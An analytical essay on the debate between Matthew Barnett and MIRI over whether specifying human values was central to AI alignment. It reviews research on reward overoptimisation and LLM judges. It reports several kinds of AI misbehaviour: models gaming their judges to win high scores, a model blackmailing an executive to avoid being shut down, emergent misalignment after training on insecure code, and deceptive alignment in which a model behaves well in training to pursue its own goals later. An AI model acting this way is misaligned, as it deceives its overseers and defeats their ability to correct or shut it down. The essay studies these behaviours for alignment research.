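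Bensinger, who had worked on MIRI's main write-ups of the cauldron example, said it was meant to show that even a small task is hard to express as a consistent ranking of outcomes that an AI could maximise without serious side effects, and that no obvious patch fixes this. He said it was never a prediction that AIs would misunderstand words like "fill" and "cauldron". MIRI was studying simplified problems to find out what was missing from the theory of rational agents, and Bensinger said it would never have occurred to him to check whether a neural network could fill a bucket. Even if one could have done so in 2016, he suspected MIRI would still have used the scene, because it is well known and makes utility functions and off switches easier to picture.

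He now thinks the cauldron example confuses people and prefers the strawberry problem, in which an AI has to make two strawberries identical down to their cells, though not their molecules, without harmful side effects. Unlike filling a cauldron, this task requires dangerous abilities.

The talk supports both interpretations. The missing terms, which Soares calls only the "first difficulty", are a fault in what Mickey wrote. A value function like Barnett's would help with this fault, because it would give a flooded workshop a low score without anyone listing floods in advance. The calculation also shows a fault that a longer list wouldn't fix, because a strong optimiser always has some use for a little more certainty. Soares advised beginning with goals of limited scope rather than trying to "solve" all of morality, so he wasn't asking for a complete specification of human values.

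The commenter dsj didn't accept that the example was only about theory. As dsj remembered it, MIRI had said repeatedly that nobody knew how to direct a general AI to do simple, everyday tasks without it wanting to take over the world. dsj thought GPT-4 was roughly such an AI, and that MIRI had been stuck picturing AI as an expected-utility maximiser. Bensinger's own account strengthens this objection, because he included training among the things that don't make an AI predictably easier to aim at a small task. MIRI's side can reply that GPT-4 isn't a strong optimiser. That reply defends the mathematics but doesn't show how many useful AIs the mathematics describes.

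### Texts, memories and readers

The texts deserve the most weight because nobody wrote them with GPT-4 in mind. But from 2008 to 2017, MIRI's writers were mostly arguing with people who thought a clever AI would automatically be good, or that a simple rule would keep it safe. To answer these people, MIRI's writers only had to show that the AI's goal could be wrong, so they had little reason to distinguish the different ways it could be wrong.

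The authors' recollections help explain what they meant by a term. Bensinger recalls that MIRI reluctantly adopted "value specification" in 2014 as a label for the part of alignment that would remain once you could make an AI reliably maximise diamonds. He says this part struck them as "a smallish but nontrivial part of the problem", and admits that the label was vague and probably confused people. His account is specific and partly against his own interest, so it is more credible than a general denial. But the authors are defending their record, and their memories may have changed along with their views. Bensinger's counter-quotations are better evidence than his memory, though many of them show only that MIRI expected AIs to understand people, which Barnett had already granted.

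Martin Randall, in a review of *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, thought people gave the authors' memories too much authority, because someone who read the essays in 2024 knows their contents better than someone who last read them in 2008, even if that person wrote them. He thought *Magical Categories* was about categories, as its title suggests, and not always about an AI's preferences. He also complained that the denials make the young Yudkowsky look like a bad writer who attracted bad readers. Randall is right about the essays' wording, but an author can still know which of several possible meanings he intended, especially for a term as loose as "value specification".

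Readers at the time understood these essays in more than one way, and some were already thinking about what drives an AI. In 2008, a commenter on *Magical Categories* asked why an AI couldn't simply be the same as Hibbard, and another replied that the hard part was to increase intelligence while preserving values. A third thought that an AI built to maximise smiles would behave well early on mainly to trick its programmers.

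Others took the essay to be about data. *Seq Rerun Magical Categories* (2012), a LessWrong discussion from a project to reread Yudkowsky's old posts, summarizes the essay as claiming that we underestimate how complex our own categories are. One reader joked about making people answer a moral question before they could post a comment, such as whether Bob is truly happy if he takes a drug that makes him report great satisfaction and he no longer chooses to leave his house. The reader guessed that collecting a reasonable set of answers would take longer than the universe will last. Language models learned from text that people had already written, so nobody had to collect the answers one at a time.

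Tor Økland Barstad, a commenter in 2023, remembered being puzzled by MIRI's talks when they were new, because they seemed to give much more attention to choosing the objective than to making a system pursue it. Bensinger agreed that, in retrospect, MIRI should have been more explicit about inner alignment. He explained that MIRI hadn't needed inner alignment to illustrate the problem in its introduction to corrigibility. So Barnett was not the first person to have this impression, and MIRI's choice of examples helped create it.

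### Hard, central, or the only hard part

Barnett was right that the difficulty of specifying values was part of the case MIRI's writers made. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that people underestimate how hard it is to describe a concept directly or teach it through examples. The technical agenda calls it implausible to write out the operators' intentions even for simple tasks, and the Arbital page reports that no proposed rule for finding human values has survived. But the function these writers wanted was often more demanding than Barnett's, so GPT-4 doesn't show that all of these claims were wrong.

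The writings clearly describe specifying values as central if that means getting the right content into an AI's goals by any route. Yudkowsky called communication "the real problem", and Soares put value learning first when he described the critical work. The evidence is much weaker for Barnett's narrower sense, which is producing a function that people can query, whether or not any AI cares about it. Only the Arbital passage treats something like this as close to a complete solution, and the function it describes is far beyond GPT-4. The agenda lists value specification alongside reliability and tolerance of errors, which is compatible with Bensinger's memory that MIRI considered value specification a smaller part.

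The writings treat specifying values as one hard part of the problem but not the only one, and Barnett never claimed otherwise. The agenda warns that an AI could know its intended goals without pursuing them, and the smile-maximising AI described in 2016 hides its plans from people it understands. Barnett was disputing the claim that MIRI had only ever thought it hard to make an AI care about human values. The texts support him on this, and even Bensinger's phrase "smallish but nontrivial" allows for some difficulty in choosing what the AI should care about.

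## Whether a model's moral judgement is good enough to optimise for

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett described value specification in two ways. He wanted a function whose outputs closely match ordinary people's judgements, and he also called it a function "that can be optimized safely". He treated these as the same thing, but a function can meet the first description without meeting the second. It might match people's judgements on almost every outcome they would think to ask about, and still give a very high score to something terrible that nobody has thought of.

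How much a model's mistakes in moral judgement matter depends on how its judgements are used. Suppose a model scores 10,000 evacuation plans for an office block and gets all but one right, but gives its highest score to the one it gets wrong, a plan that locks everyone in the basement. A manager who asks the model about five of the plans at random has a 1 in 2,000 chance of coming across the mistake, while a planner that scores all 10,000 and picks the best will always choose the basement plan.

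### Concepts "robustly worth optimizing for"

Soares tried several times to work out why Barnett thought GPT-4's moral answers were important. He imagined asking a model what to do if Alice is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. He didn't doubt that GPT-4 could give a good answer, such as calling an ambulance. But he thought the hard part of specifying values was "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for", meaning concepts that would lead to a good future even if a superintelligence pursued them as hard as it could.

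In his view, you can't find these concepts by answering dilemmas about as well as a person does. He thought people use much more than their answers to dilemmas when they work out which futures are good, so he wasn't just asking for better answers. For example, a civilisation of uploaded people (human minds running on computers) might eventually build a wonderful future, but you couldn't recover that ability from a list of their moral verdicts.

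Soares also remembered Yudkowsky making a similar argument years earlier, though he hadn't looked up where. An AI in training might wonder whether its goal is to do what people value or what they approve of. It can test this by building something that looks good to people but isn't. If its trainers approve, their honest answers teach it the wrong goal, which is to do what people approve of.

Barnett thought Soares was underrating GPT-4, which shows a much subtler grasp of morality in a long conversation than the flat tyre example suggests. He assumed that ordinary people can pick out concepts worth optimising for, and asked Soares to name something people could do in this area that models wouldn't be able to do by, say, 2028. Soares replied that ordinary people can't pick out such concepts either, at least not directly or in a form that anyone could connect to a superintelligence. He suggested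 one test for models, but thought it was only loosely related to the ability he had in mind.

This surprised Barnett, who asked whether Soares meant that nobody could do it or that only extraordinary people could. Soares answered that sufficiently careful people could, if they were allowed to use indirection. Indirection means telling an AI to pursue whatever people would conclude after careful thought, without first working out that conclusion. CEV is one such proposal.

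Soares thought indirection was probably the right way to describe goodness to a computer, and that learning values wasn't "all that hard" if you could assume it worked. He estimated that the whole task of picking something worth optimising was less than 20% of the alignment problem, and that most of the rest was getting an AI to aim at anything at all.

This is a large concession to Barnett. If developers can refer to human values without describing them, then the complexity of those values is no longer the main obstacle to choosing a good target. Developers still have to decide whose conclusions the AI should follow. Soares expected much worse results from following a language model's idea of people than from following careful people, because small flaws in the model's representation of people doing philosophy would lead to large differences in its conclusions. He offered no evidence for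 this, and hardly any existed in 2023. A language model could still help in a more limited way, by supplying the meanings of "people" and "careful thought", which an AI needs before it can follow the instruction.

### How good the judgement has to be

One commenter thought Barnett and MIRI disagreed mainly about how good a model's moral judgement has to be. In the commenter's view, GPT-4's judgement might be "pretty good", but the standard rises as an AI gains more ability and more influence over the world. The commenter argued that MIRI had always asked for more than ordinary human judgement, and gave coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as an example.

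Barnett had expected this reply and found it inconsistent with MIRI's own examples. Mickey's broom doesn't need superhuman moral judgement to see that it shouldn't flood the workshop. Yudkowsky had also said he would prefer that people enhance human intelligence, or upload alignment researchers, before anyone builds a general AI from scratch, but the enhanced or uploaded people wouldn't have superhuman moral judgement either.

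Barnett took CEV to be an aspiration for a world that had solved every part of alignment. He pointed to the 2022 "List of Lethalities", where Yudkowsky asked for something like "please don't disassemble literally everyone with probability roughly 1" and thought that existing techniques wouldn't achieve even that. Yudkowsky wrote that he wasn't asking for an AI with exactly human values, or for one that could settle dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree.

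Barnett then asked whether a very moral and intelligent person who became godlike would destroy the world despite good intentions. The commenter said "probably yes", because such a person would have to leave others free while preventing catastrophes, and could easily get the balance wrong. The commenter added that morality differs between roles, so a good neighbour may be a bad judge or general, and that people have had little practice at being a good "god-emperor". The commenter understood Yudkowsky to consider enhancing human intelligence risky and only the least bad option, so Yudkowsky's preference for it doesn't show that he thinks human judgement is good enough.

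Another reader suspected that the argument was misleading, because people defended the high standard by talking about godlike AIs but illustrated the problem with a mother in a burning building. Someone answered that even a request to rescue her becomes harder to specify when the AI is more capable, because the AI has many more ways to appear to have succeeded. For example, it might realise that it only has to tell you your mother is fine and fake a phone call from her.

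Bensinger didn't think the dispute was about the moral standard. He compared three targets by how much information developers would have to put into a superintelligence's goals to reach each one. Corrigibility would need the least, though he still expected it to need a lot. Behaving like a trustworthy person would need a good deal more, and CEV far more than either. He also thought that training an AI to be highly competent works against making it corrigible, and that nobody can safely let a superintelligence practise not destroying the world.

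None of this requires anyone to solve new problems in moral philosophy. Bensinger would have been satisfied with an AI that built the scanners and computers for uploading human minds and then shut itself down, and such an AI might never need to think about anything outside one room.

Barnett's quotation from 2022 therefore counts against the commenter but not against Bensinger, who accepts the low moral bar. "Don't kill everyone" is a very modest moral demand, and any recent language model's answers will agree with it. Engineering a system that meets it can still be very hard, just as it can be hard to build a bridge that won't collapse even though everyone knows what collapsing means. Barnett's value function should be judged by how often it goes wrong when something is searching for its mistakes.

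### The argument from extreme optimisation

MIRI's writers expected such a search to be disastrous. Barnett's post mentions one version of the worry, called edge instantiation, which is that the best-scoring way to satisfy a goal is often extreme. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has set out the general argument and questioned how far it holds.

Suppose a slightly wrong utility function agrees fairly well with the true one across the situations people know. An AI that optimises very hard will search far beyond those situations, where the agreement may break down. If it does, the highest possible score on the wrong function is no evidence of real value, so you should expect the outcome with that score to be about as good as one picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter contains nothing that people care about.

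Two utility functions can agree about everyday cases but disagree about what to do with unlimited power. Carlsmith doesn't think this proves that a utility function has to be exactly right. Anyone who argues that it does would have to explain when the agreement breaks down, and why. He also points out that the argument applies to people. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. They agree about most everyday cases, but with unlimited power one group would fill the universe with bliss and the other might prefer it empty. Some of his friends hold views about pleasure that Yudkowsky thinks would remove nearly all value from the future if acted on.

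If the argument applies to most human beings as well as to GPT-4, it is a reason not to optimise for any person's or model's judgement without limit, rather than a special reason to distrust a model's. And if something keeps the differences between people from being so disastrous, the same thing might help with AI. Carlsmith mentions values that "saturate", so that having more of something eventually stops mattering much.

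One of Barnett's readers argued more hopefully that a model that has learned human values will have learned "don't over-optimise" as one of them, since people can see that pursuing one value to its extreme has terrible results. That seems right for extremes the model can recognise, but it doesn't help with a plan that scores well because the model has misjudged it.

### How a score stops tracking what it measures

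Researchers can measure some of this. Overoptimisation happens when someone pushes an imperfect score so hard that it keeps rising while what it was supposed to measure gets worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the classic experiment at OpenAI a few months before GPT-4 came out, and described it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

Human ratings are expensive, so "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a large reward model in place of human raters and called its scores the "gold" reward. The paper trained smaller reward models to imitate the large one, using most of its 100,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. It then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models and measured how the gold reward changed.

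One way to optimise is best-of-*n* sampling, in which a model writes *n* answers and the imitation picks its favourite. The larger *n* is, the further the chosen answers move from what the model would normally write. KL divergence measures this distance, and is zero when nothing has changed. For best-of-*n* it is

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*,

using natural logarithms. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward follows

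R(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *bd*).

Here *a* describes how much the answers improve at first, and *b* how quickly the imitation's errors offset that improvement. If *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, the gain is 0.9 at *d* = 1, peaks at 2.5 at *d* = 5, and falls to zero at *d* = 10. At *d* = 12 it is −2.4, which is worse than no optimisation. Someone who watched only the imitation's score could easily miss the decline.

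These values of *a* and *b* are only illustrative. Gao and colleagues tried up to 60,000 answers per question, which gives a *d* of about 3.2. Reaching 5 would require roughly 200 billion. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, can reach a larger *d*. The gold reward then follows a slightly different formula, R(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*), but it still rises and then falls.

Larger reward models had a smaller *b*, so they could withstand more optimisation, and more training data also helped. This is encouraging for Barnett, who expected the judges to keep improving. But the experiment did not test two things that matter to Soares. The gold model was correct by definition, so the experiment could not measure the difference between what people approve of and what they want. The language models were also too weak to manipulate their judge deliberately, and Gao and colleagues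 warned that the pattern might not hold once models could.

### Language models as judges

By 2025, developers often used a language model to judge model outputs, much as Barnett had proposed. The judges in the newer experiments mostly score general helpfulness rather than morality, but the experiments test the same question of whether a judge that matches human verdicts stays reliable when a model is optimised for its scores.

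In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked out which of a judge's errors do the most damage. In a standard form of training, an answer with score *r* gains weight in proportion to e^(*r*/β), where a smaller β means stronger optimisation. With β = 0.1, an answer that scores 0.95 gains about 90 times as much weight as one that scores 0.5. Mistakes about mediocre answers therefore matter very little compared with mistakes about the highest-scoring ones. In their calculations, a judge that ranked only the best tenth of answers correctly did almost as well as a perfect judge under moderate optimisation.

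Zhang and colleagues then tested rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria that a language model checks. The rubrics agreed with the reference judge on 66% to 70% of comparisons between weaker answers, but on only 40% to 49% of comparisons between stronger ones, with ties counted as errors. So the rubrics were least reliable where training put the most weight. When the researchers rewrote the rubrics by comparing several excellent answers, accuracy on the stronger answers improved and the decline came later in training.

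This means that average agreement with people is the wrong measure for Barnett's proposal. A value function could match ordinary verdicts 99% of the time and still do badly if the remaining 1% includes the outcomes it rates highest. A possible remedy is for developers to concentrate on making the highest ratings accurate. According to *CARE* (2026), they have to keep doing this throughout training, because the model starts to produce new kinds of answers that a rubric written beforehand doesn't cover.

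Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, give the clearest support for Soares. They used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to match its scores, which ran from 0 to 9. On an agreement scale where 100 is perfect, one small judge that scored answers immediately reached about 88, and another that reasoned before scoring reached about 86. Both looked like good specifications of the gold judge's scoring standards.

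Models learned to exploit both kinds of judge. Those trained against the judges without reasoning soon earned almost perfect scores from them, while the gold judge's scores fell. With the reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores kept rising too, but Liu and colleagues read the best-scoring model's answers and found that it no longer did what users asked. It had learned to write text that persuaded the judges to give it high marks. The same trick worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark for creative writing, where this small model beat a much stronger one about 90% of the time. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to warn it about the trick didn't help.

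These were small models, and a person reading the answers could see at once that something was wrong. But a weak model found a serious error in much stronger judges just by trying many answers, and the agreement figures had not shown it. Stronger AIs would have more ways to find such errors, and their answers might be harder for people to check.

A judge's measured agreement with humans can be misleading even before anyone optimises against the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a language model used to judge software projects. Developers tuned the judge on 15 examples until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but on the full set of 54 it agreed only 51.9% of the time.

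More feedback helps less than one might hope. A model can supply ratings far more cheaply than people can, which was the best answer to Bensinger's objection about phoning a friend. But Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit on what any number of comparisons can achieve in a simplified model of training. If σ is the spread in the true quality of answers, M the number of comparisons, K the permitted KL divergence and *p* the share of answers that are relevant to a given question, the expected gain is at most

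σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2*p*M)}).

If σ = 1, *p* = 1 and divergence is unrestricted, the limit is about 5.2 with 300,000 comparisons and about 6.4 with 300 million, so a thousand times as much feedback raises the limit by less than a quarter. Their experiments with real reward models fitted the same pattern closely. The formula also assumes that the comparisons reflect true quality, apart from random noise. If the judge has consistent blind spots, more of its ratings will only reproduce them.

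### A proof that depends on how values generalise

None of these experiments ended in anything worse than bad answers. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, tried to show when the result would be much worse. They consider an AI that knows its environment well and maximises a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, this AI will do worse than one that acts at random, unless the objective contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. An incompetent AI is safe under these conditions because causing an extreme outcome takes skill.

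The objective has to carry a minimum amount of information about people's wishes. This minimum is roughly the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, divided by the chance that a capable AI could bring about any particular outcome. If picking out a safe outcome takes 4 bits and the chance is one in a billion, the objective has to carry at least 4 billion bits, or about 500 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger numbers for an AI that maintains a company's software, where one outcome might take terabytes to describe and a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

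Marklund and colleagues say their results apply to objectives that developers derive from human feedback or from a written constitution, so Barnett's function falls within their scope. However, their main proof assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Language models are useful as judges because this assumption is false. A model that can rate crushing people on a staircase as bad can also rate crushing them in a lift as bad. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of outcomes that share the same value, and argue that the numbers stay very large, but they leave to future work the other kinds of generalisation, on which Barnett's optimism depends.

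They also prove that limited optimisation can help. However little information an objective can contain, some objective with that much information will do better than acting without any, provided the AI doesn't pursue it too hard. This fits the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured. It also suits Barnett's immediate aim, which was roughly human-level AI, not superintelligence. Developers who stop early can benefit from an imperfect judge, but they have to know when to stop, and nobody has a gold reward for human values to check against.

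### Tests of moral judgement

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, his column in the *New York Times*. On average, the 900 people who rated the answers found GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

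This is better than the average person's judgement, which was the standard Barnett set, and the model came out only seven months after his post. But the raters judged how good the advice seemed. Soares distinguished that kind of approval from what people value, and a model trained on human approval should be especially good at winning approval.

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 realistic dilemmas to several language models and 285 Americans and compared their decisions. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. When doing the most good meant breaking a moral rule, the models showed a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing even when acting would have better results.

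A second study, with 474 participants, found that most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", however the question was worded. They tended to advise against doing something and also against refraining from it. People didn't show this bias. Both biases appeared again in everyday dilemmas from Reddit, with 491 participants. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training probably caused the biases.

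Omission bias fits within Barnett's standard, since people have it too and disagree about whether it is a mistake. The bias towards "no" is harder to reconcile with that standard, because a value function should give an outcome one value, and these models gave different verdicts on the same choice depending on the wording. An adviser can work around this by asking twice with different wording. But if a planner in the office block writes the descriptions of its own plans, it could raise its score by changing a description without changing the plan.

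Both papers tested models that are now old, and developers may well have fixed these faults. Barnett's forecast that models would soon judge about as well as people has held up well on ordinary dilemmas. These tests can't settle his disagreement with Soares, because the researchers chose realistic dilemmas, whereas an optimiser would select the cases on which the model is most wrong.

### Specifications in ordinary language

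Developers now write down in ordinary prose how they want a model to behave and use the text in training, which MIRI's technical agenda didn't foresee. Anthropic introduced a version of this in 2022, called Constitutional AI. A model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to a short list of principles, and a model then compared pairs of answers to supply the training signal.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its Claude models. In it, Anthropic explains its reasons at length and mostly asks the model to use its judgement, apart from a few absolute prohibitions. Anthropic doesn't define words such as "good" and "wise", but tells the model that they have their ordinary meanings.

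OpenAI first published its own document, the Model Spec, in May 2024. Much of it is about whose instructions a model should follow when the company, a software developer and a user want different things. OpenAI has also trained its reasoning models on its safety policies, so that they can recall the relevant policy and reason about how it applies before they answer. During this training, another model scores the answers against the policies.

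The technical agenda called it implausible to write out everything an operator intends in a form a machine can use. Strictly speaking, this is still true, but neither company needs to write out everything because the model can already infer what most of the words imply. In 2013 Bensinger objected that you couldn't simply tell a young AI to become good, because somebody would have to turn that sentence into code. Developers can now give a model that instruction in plain English. When Anthropic tells a model to be good in the ordinary sense of the word, it is also using a simple form of the indirection that Soares favoured.

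This is strong evidence for Barnett's claim that it has become much easier to tell a machine what you want, but weaker evidence that the result is safe to optimise. A constitution doesn't give scores, so a model has to read it and judge each answer, and that model can make the same errors that Liu and colleagues found. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to put safety, which includes not undermining human oversight, above its own ethical judgement, because training may have left it with flawed values or mistaken beliefs. Anthropic would have much less reason to ask for this if it were confident that the model's idea of "good" would remain reliable under unlimited optimisation.

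## Whether a model that knows human values comes to act on them

Even if a language model's moral judgement is good enough to build on, it may not determine what the model does. If it doesn't, Barnett's historical claim could still be right, but his optimism would be unfounded, because a value function only helps if some AI acts on it.

Training a model to act on human values is probably easier if the model already has a concept of what people want, because training doesn't have to build that concept from nothing. It may still be hard, because training could lead the model to act on one of its other concepts instead.

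### The gap between the wanted goal and its rivals

A commenter under Barnett's post set out this problem in 2023, using an argument that Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has developed elsewhere. The argument concerns how many bits it takes to describe a goal to a system that already has a world model. Describing human welfare from scratch might take an enormous number of bits. A system that already has the concept needs only enough bits to pick it out from its other concepts, and the better its world model, the fewer it needs.

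The commenter accepted all this but pointed out that a better world model makes every other goal easier to specify too. A world model that represents people well already includes concepts of what they approve of and what the trainers are likely to reward. The relevant measure is therefore how easy the wanted goal is to specify compared with its rivals.

Suppose training favours simple goals, so that each goal starts with a probability proportional to 2^−K(*g* given *W*). In an invented example, the wanted goal takes 40 bits and a rival takes 30, and both fit the training data equally well. The odds in favour of the rival are then

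2^−30 / 2^−40 = 2^10 = 1,024 to 1.

If a better world model shortens each goal's description by 15 bits, the wanted goal takes 25 bits and the rival takes 15, so the odds against the wanted goal are still 1,024 to 1. The odds improve only if the wanted goal's description shrinks by more than the rival's. At 22 and 20 bits, for example, they would be 4 to 1. GPT-4's good answers suggest that the wanted goal's description has become much shorter, but they are little evidence of how its length compares with the rival's.

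Rival goals can also be more likely as a group than the wanted goal, even if none of them is simpler, because there are so many. If the wanted goal and 1,000 rivals each take 40 bits to specify, the rivals together are 1,000 times as likely. The commenter thought the main arguments for deceptive alignment worked this way. A deceptively aligned model has some long-term goal of its own and behaves well in training so that it can pursue that goal later. Almost any long-term goal would give it a reason to do this, so a great many goals could lead to deceptive alignment.

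The example makes the strong assumption that training draws from all the goals that fit the data, weighted by simplicity. Real training adjusts a network in small steps, and what the network learns early may affect what it can easily learn later, a possibility the commenter allowed for.

The example also assumes that both goals fit the training data equally well. Suppose instead that training includes ten situations in which the rewarded action is twice as likely under the wanted goal as under the rival. Those ten situations would exactly cancel the rival's advantage, and another ten would put the wanted goal ahead by 1,024 to 1. This is a good reason to train on varied cases, but doing so doesn't help against a deceptive model, which would take the rewarded action every time.

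In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, Carlsmith explains that Hubinger's bits measure the length of an imagined program, written in a language such as Python, that does what the network does. That length depends on the language. Translating between two languages can easily add more than 10 bits, so a different language might make the wanted goal the simpler one. One of Hubinger's readers suggested a more charitable measure, based on the share of a network's possible starting weights that corresponds to each kind of model. This is closer to how networks learn, but nobody knows how to calculate it for a goal like human welfare.

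The argument therefore shows that a better world model doesn't automatically help, but not that training will fail to produce the intended goal. The commenter thought the success of language models suggested that pure prediction might be a fairly simple goal, and simpler than human values, but said it "could go either way" whether prediction was also simpler than a deceptive goal.

### What an agent would learn from a judge

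Kokotajlo's three possible objectives for an agent trained on a model's verdicts are a concrete version of the same problem. In the office block, they would lead to these choices:

| What the controller seeks | In an ordinary drill | If it could alter the scores | If the judge overrates a harmful plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high score | Evacuates everyone safely | Alters them | Chooses the harmful plan |
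| The score an untampered judge would give | Evacuates everyone safely | Leaves them alone | Chooses the harmful plan |
| The safety of the people inside | Evacuates everyone safely | Leaves them alone | Rejects the harmful plan |

Unusual cases can distinguish these controllers where ordinary drills can't, but training on those cases may do harm. When the judge overrates a harmful plan, the controller that protects people scores lower than the other two, so training makes it less likely to protect people in future.

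A more accurate judge overrates fewer harmful plans, so it does less of this damage. This answers the claim that better specification does nothing for inner alignment, and Barnett could have emphasised it more. But even a perfect judge leaves the high-score objective in place, because a model could still get a higher reward by altering the scores. Developers would have to protect the scores from tampering or penalise the attempts they catch.

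Kokotajlo also thought that smarter AIs would find new ways to generalise from the same training. One is to "play the training game", which means working out what the trainers reward and doing that. A model that understands people can do this, unlike a simple controller, which can't recognise that it is being trained. Knowledge of human values can therefore help a model pursue reward as well as act on those values.

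### Predicting preferences or having them

Many people on MIRI's side describe language models as predictors of human preferences. The reader who had asked how anyone could know this objected that what happens inside the network can't be determined from its training score. Developers first train a model by scoring its predictions of text, but the score could come from a system that predicts an answer, chooses one, or wants to complete the task. The reader could trace a long argument from the scoring formula, through information theory, to the axioms of probability, but thought none of it supported such a strong claim about a model's internals. On pessimistic days, the reader wondered whether people believed the claim because researchers write "predictive loss function" next to their formulas.

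Max H replied that he meant much less by the phrase. A model outputs probabilities for the next word, and programmers decide what to do with them. He thought GPT-4 fitted neither of the extreme descriptions of models, as parrots that repeat statistical patterns or as an "alien actress" playing human roles. He would readily accept that a complete computer emulation of a human brain had preferences, but before saying the same of anything else, he would want to see an agent of roughly human ability. He also thought a future model might combine superhuman intelligence with the motivations of a mouse or a lizard.

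The commenter hairyfigment suggested a thought experiment. If you greatly increased a person's mental abilities, they would probably work out a consistent set of preferences from their conflicting desires. If you did the same to a language model, it would get better at predicting what such a person would say, but wouldn't automatically care about that person's values. The argument is persuasive for a model that has only learned to predict text, but less so for later models, because developers also train them to complete tasks and reward them for the results.

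The reader's challenge applies to optimists too. If nobody can show that a model merely predicts human preferences, its good answers can't show that it holds them. Researchers have therefore looked for cases where a model's choices differ from its stated values.

### Preferences revealed by choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They described two outcomes at a time, asked a model which it preferred, and repeated this for many pairs drawn from about 500 outcomes. They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices. Their method gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is

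Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ*x*² + σ*y*²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* is ahead by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted this description better. They were also less likely to have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. But the models also had some preferences that no developer would have chosen. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about 10 American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

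This is some evidence that models have something like preferences, and MIRI's side can point out that the preferences weren't the intended ones. However, the model had to choose between two lives and couldn't rate them as equally valuable, so the calculation could turn a slight but consistent lean towards one country into a large exchange rate. The questions were also about hypothetical outcomes, and the model didn't have to act on its answers.

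*Mind the Value-Action Gap* by Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) compares models' stated values with the actions they choose. The researchers used 56 values, such as loyalty and wealth, in 12 countries and 11 areas of life. For each combination, they wrote one action that fitted the value and one that went against it, for a total of 14,784 actions. Models' choices often failed to match their stated values, and the size of the gap varied between models and situations. Psychologists had studied the same kind of gap in people long before language models existed. The models only chose between written options, so the study can't show what they would do with real tools.

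Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to testing whether models act on the values they know in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). They gave 16 models control of email accounts at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Some models blackmailed him after writing in their reasoning that it was unethical.

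This is a direct example of a model doing something just after correctly writing that it was wrong. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced, so the 96% figure is little guide to how often models would do this in ordinary use.

### How bad conduct spreads

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment* that training a model to do one bad thing can make it behave badly in general. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant put security flaws into a user's program without saying so. The examples contained no discussion of ethics or AI taking power. The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would wish for or what a bored person should do.

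The model gave misaligned answers to eight selected questions about 20% of the time, and did so less often on a wider set of questions. These answers included dangerous advice in a friendly tone and claims that AIs should rule over humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same eight questions.

The researchers also trained a model on similar insecure code, but in these examples the user said it was for a computer security class. That model didn't become broadly misaligned. The code was just as insecure in both cases, so the difference must have come from what the examples implied about the assistant writing it.

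In this experiment, training on one kind of harm changed the model's behaviour in many other areas. That part of the result is encouraging for Barnett's side because it suggests that a model's values are linked, which weakens Bensinger's point about half-learned goals. If good conduct spreads in the same way, developers don't have to teach every part of human values separately.

The experiment also supports the distinction that MIRI's side cares most about, between knowing human values and acting on them. After training on 6,000 pieces of insecure code, GPT-4o presumably knew as much about right and wrong as before, but it behaved very differently.

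Turner, Soligo and colleagues came close to measuring relative simplicity in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025). They tried to train models to give bad medical advice while behaving well otherwise, and succeeded only when they penalised changes to the models' behaviour on other subjects. Without the penalty, the models became generally misaligned. General misalignment fitted the examples with a smaller change to the weights and was more stable, so it was simpler for these models than misalignment limited to medicine.

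By the same reasoning, being good in general might be simpler than being good only where trainers have checked, which would ease worries about gaps in the training data. But the experiment compares a broad disposition with a narrow one. MIRI's side worries more that a model will want to look good instead of being good. Both of those dispositions are broad, and we don't know which is simpler.

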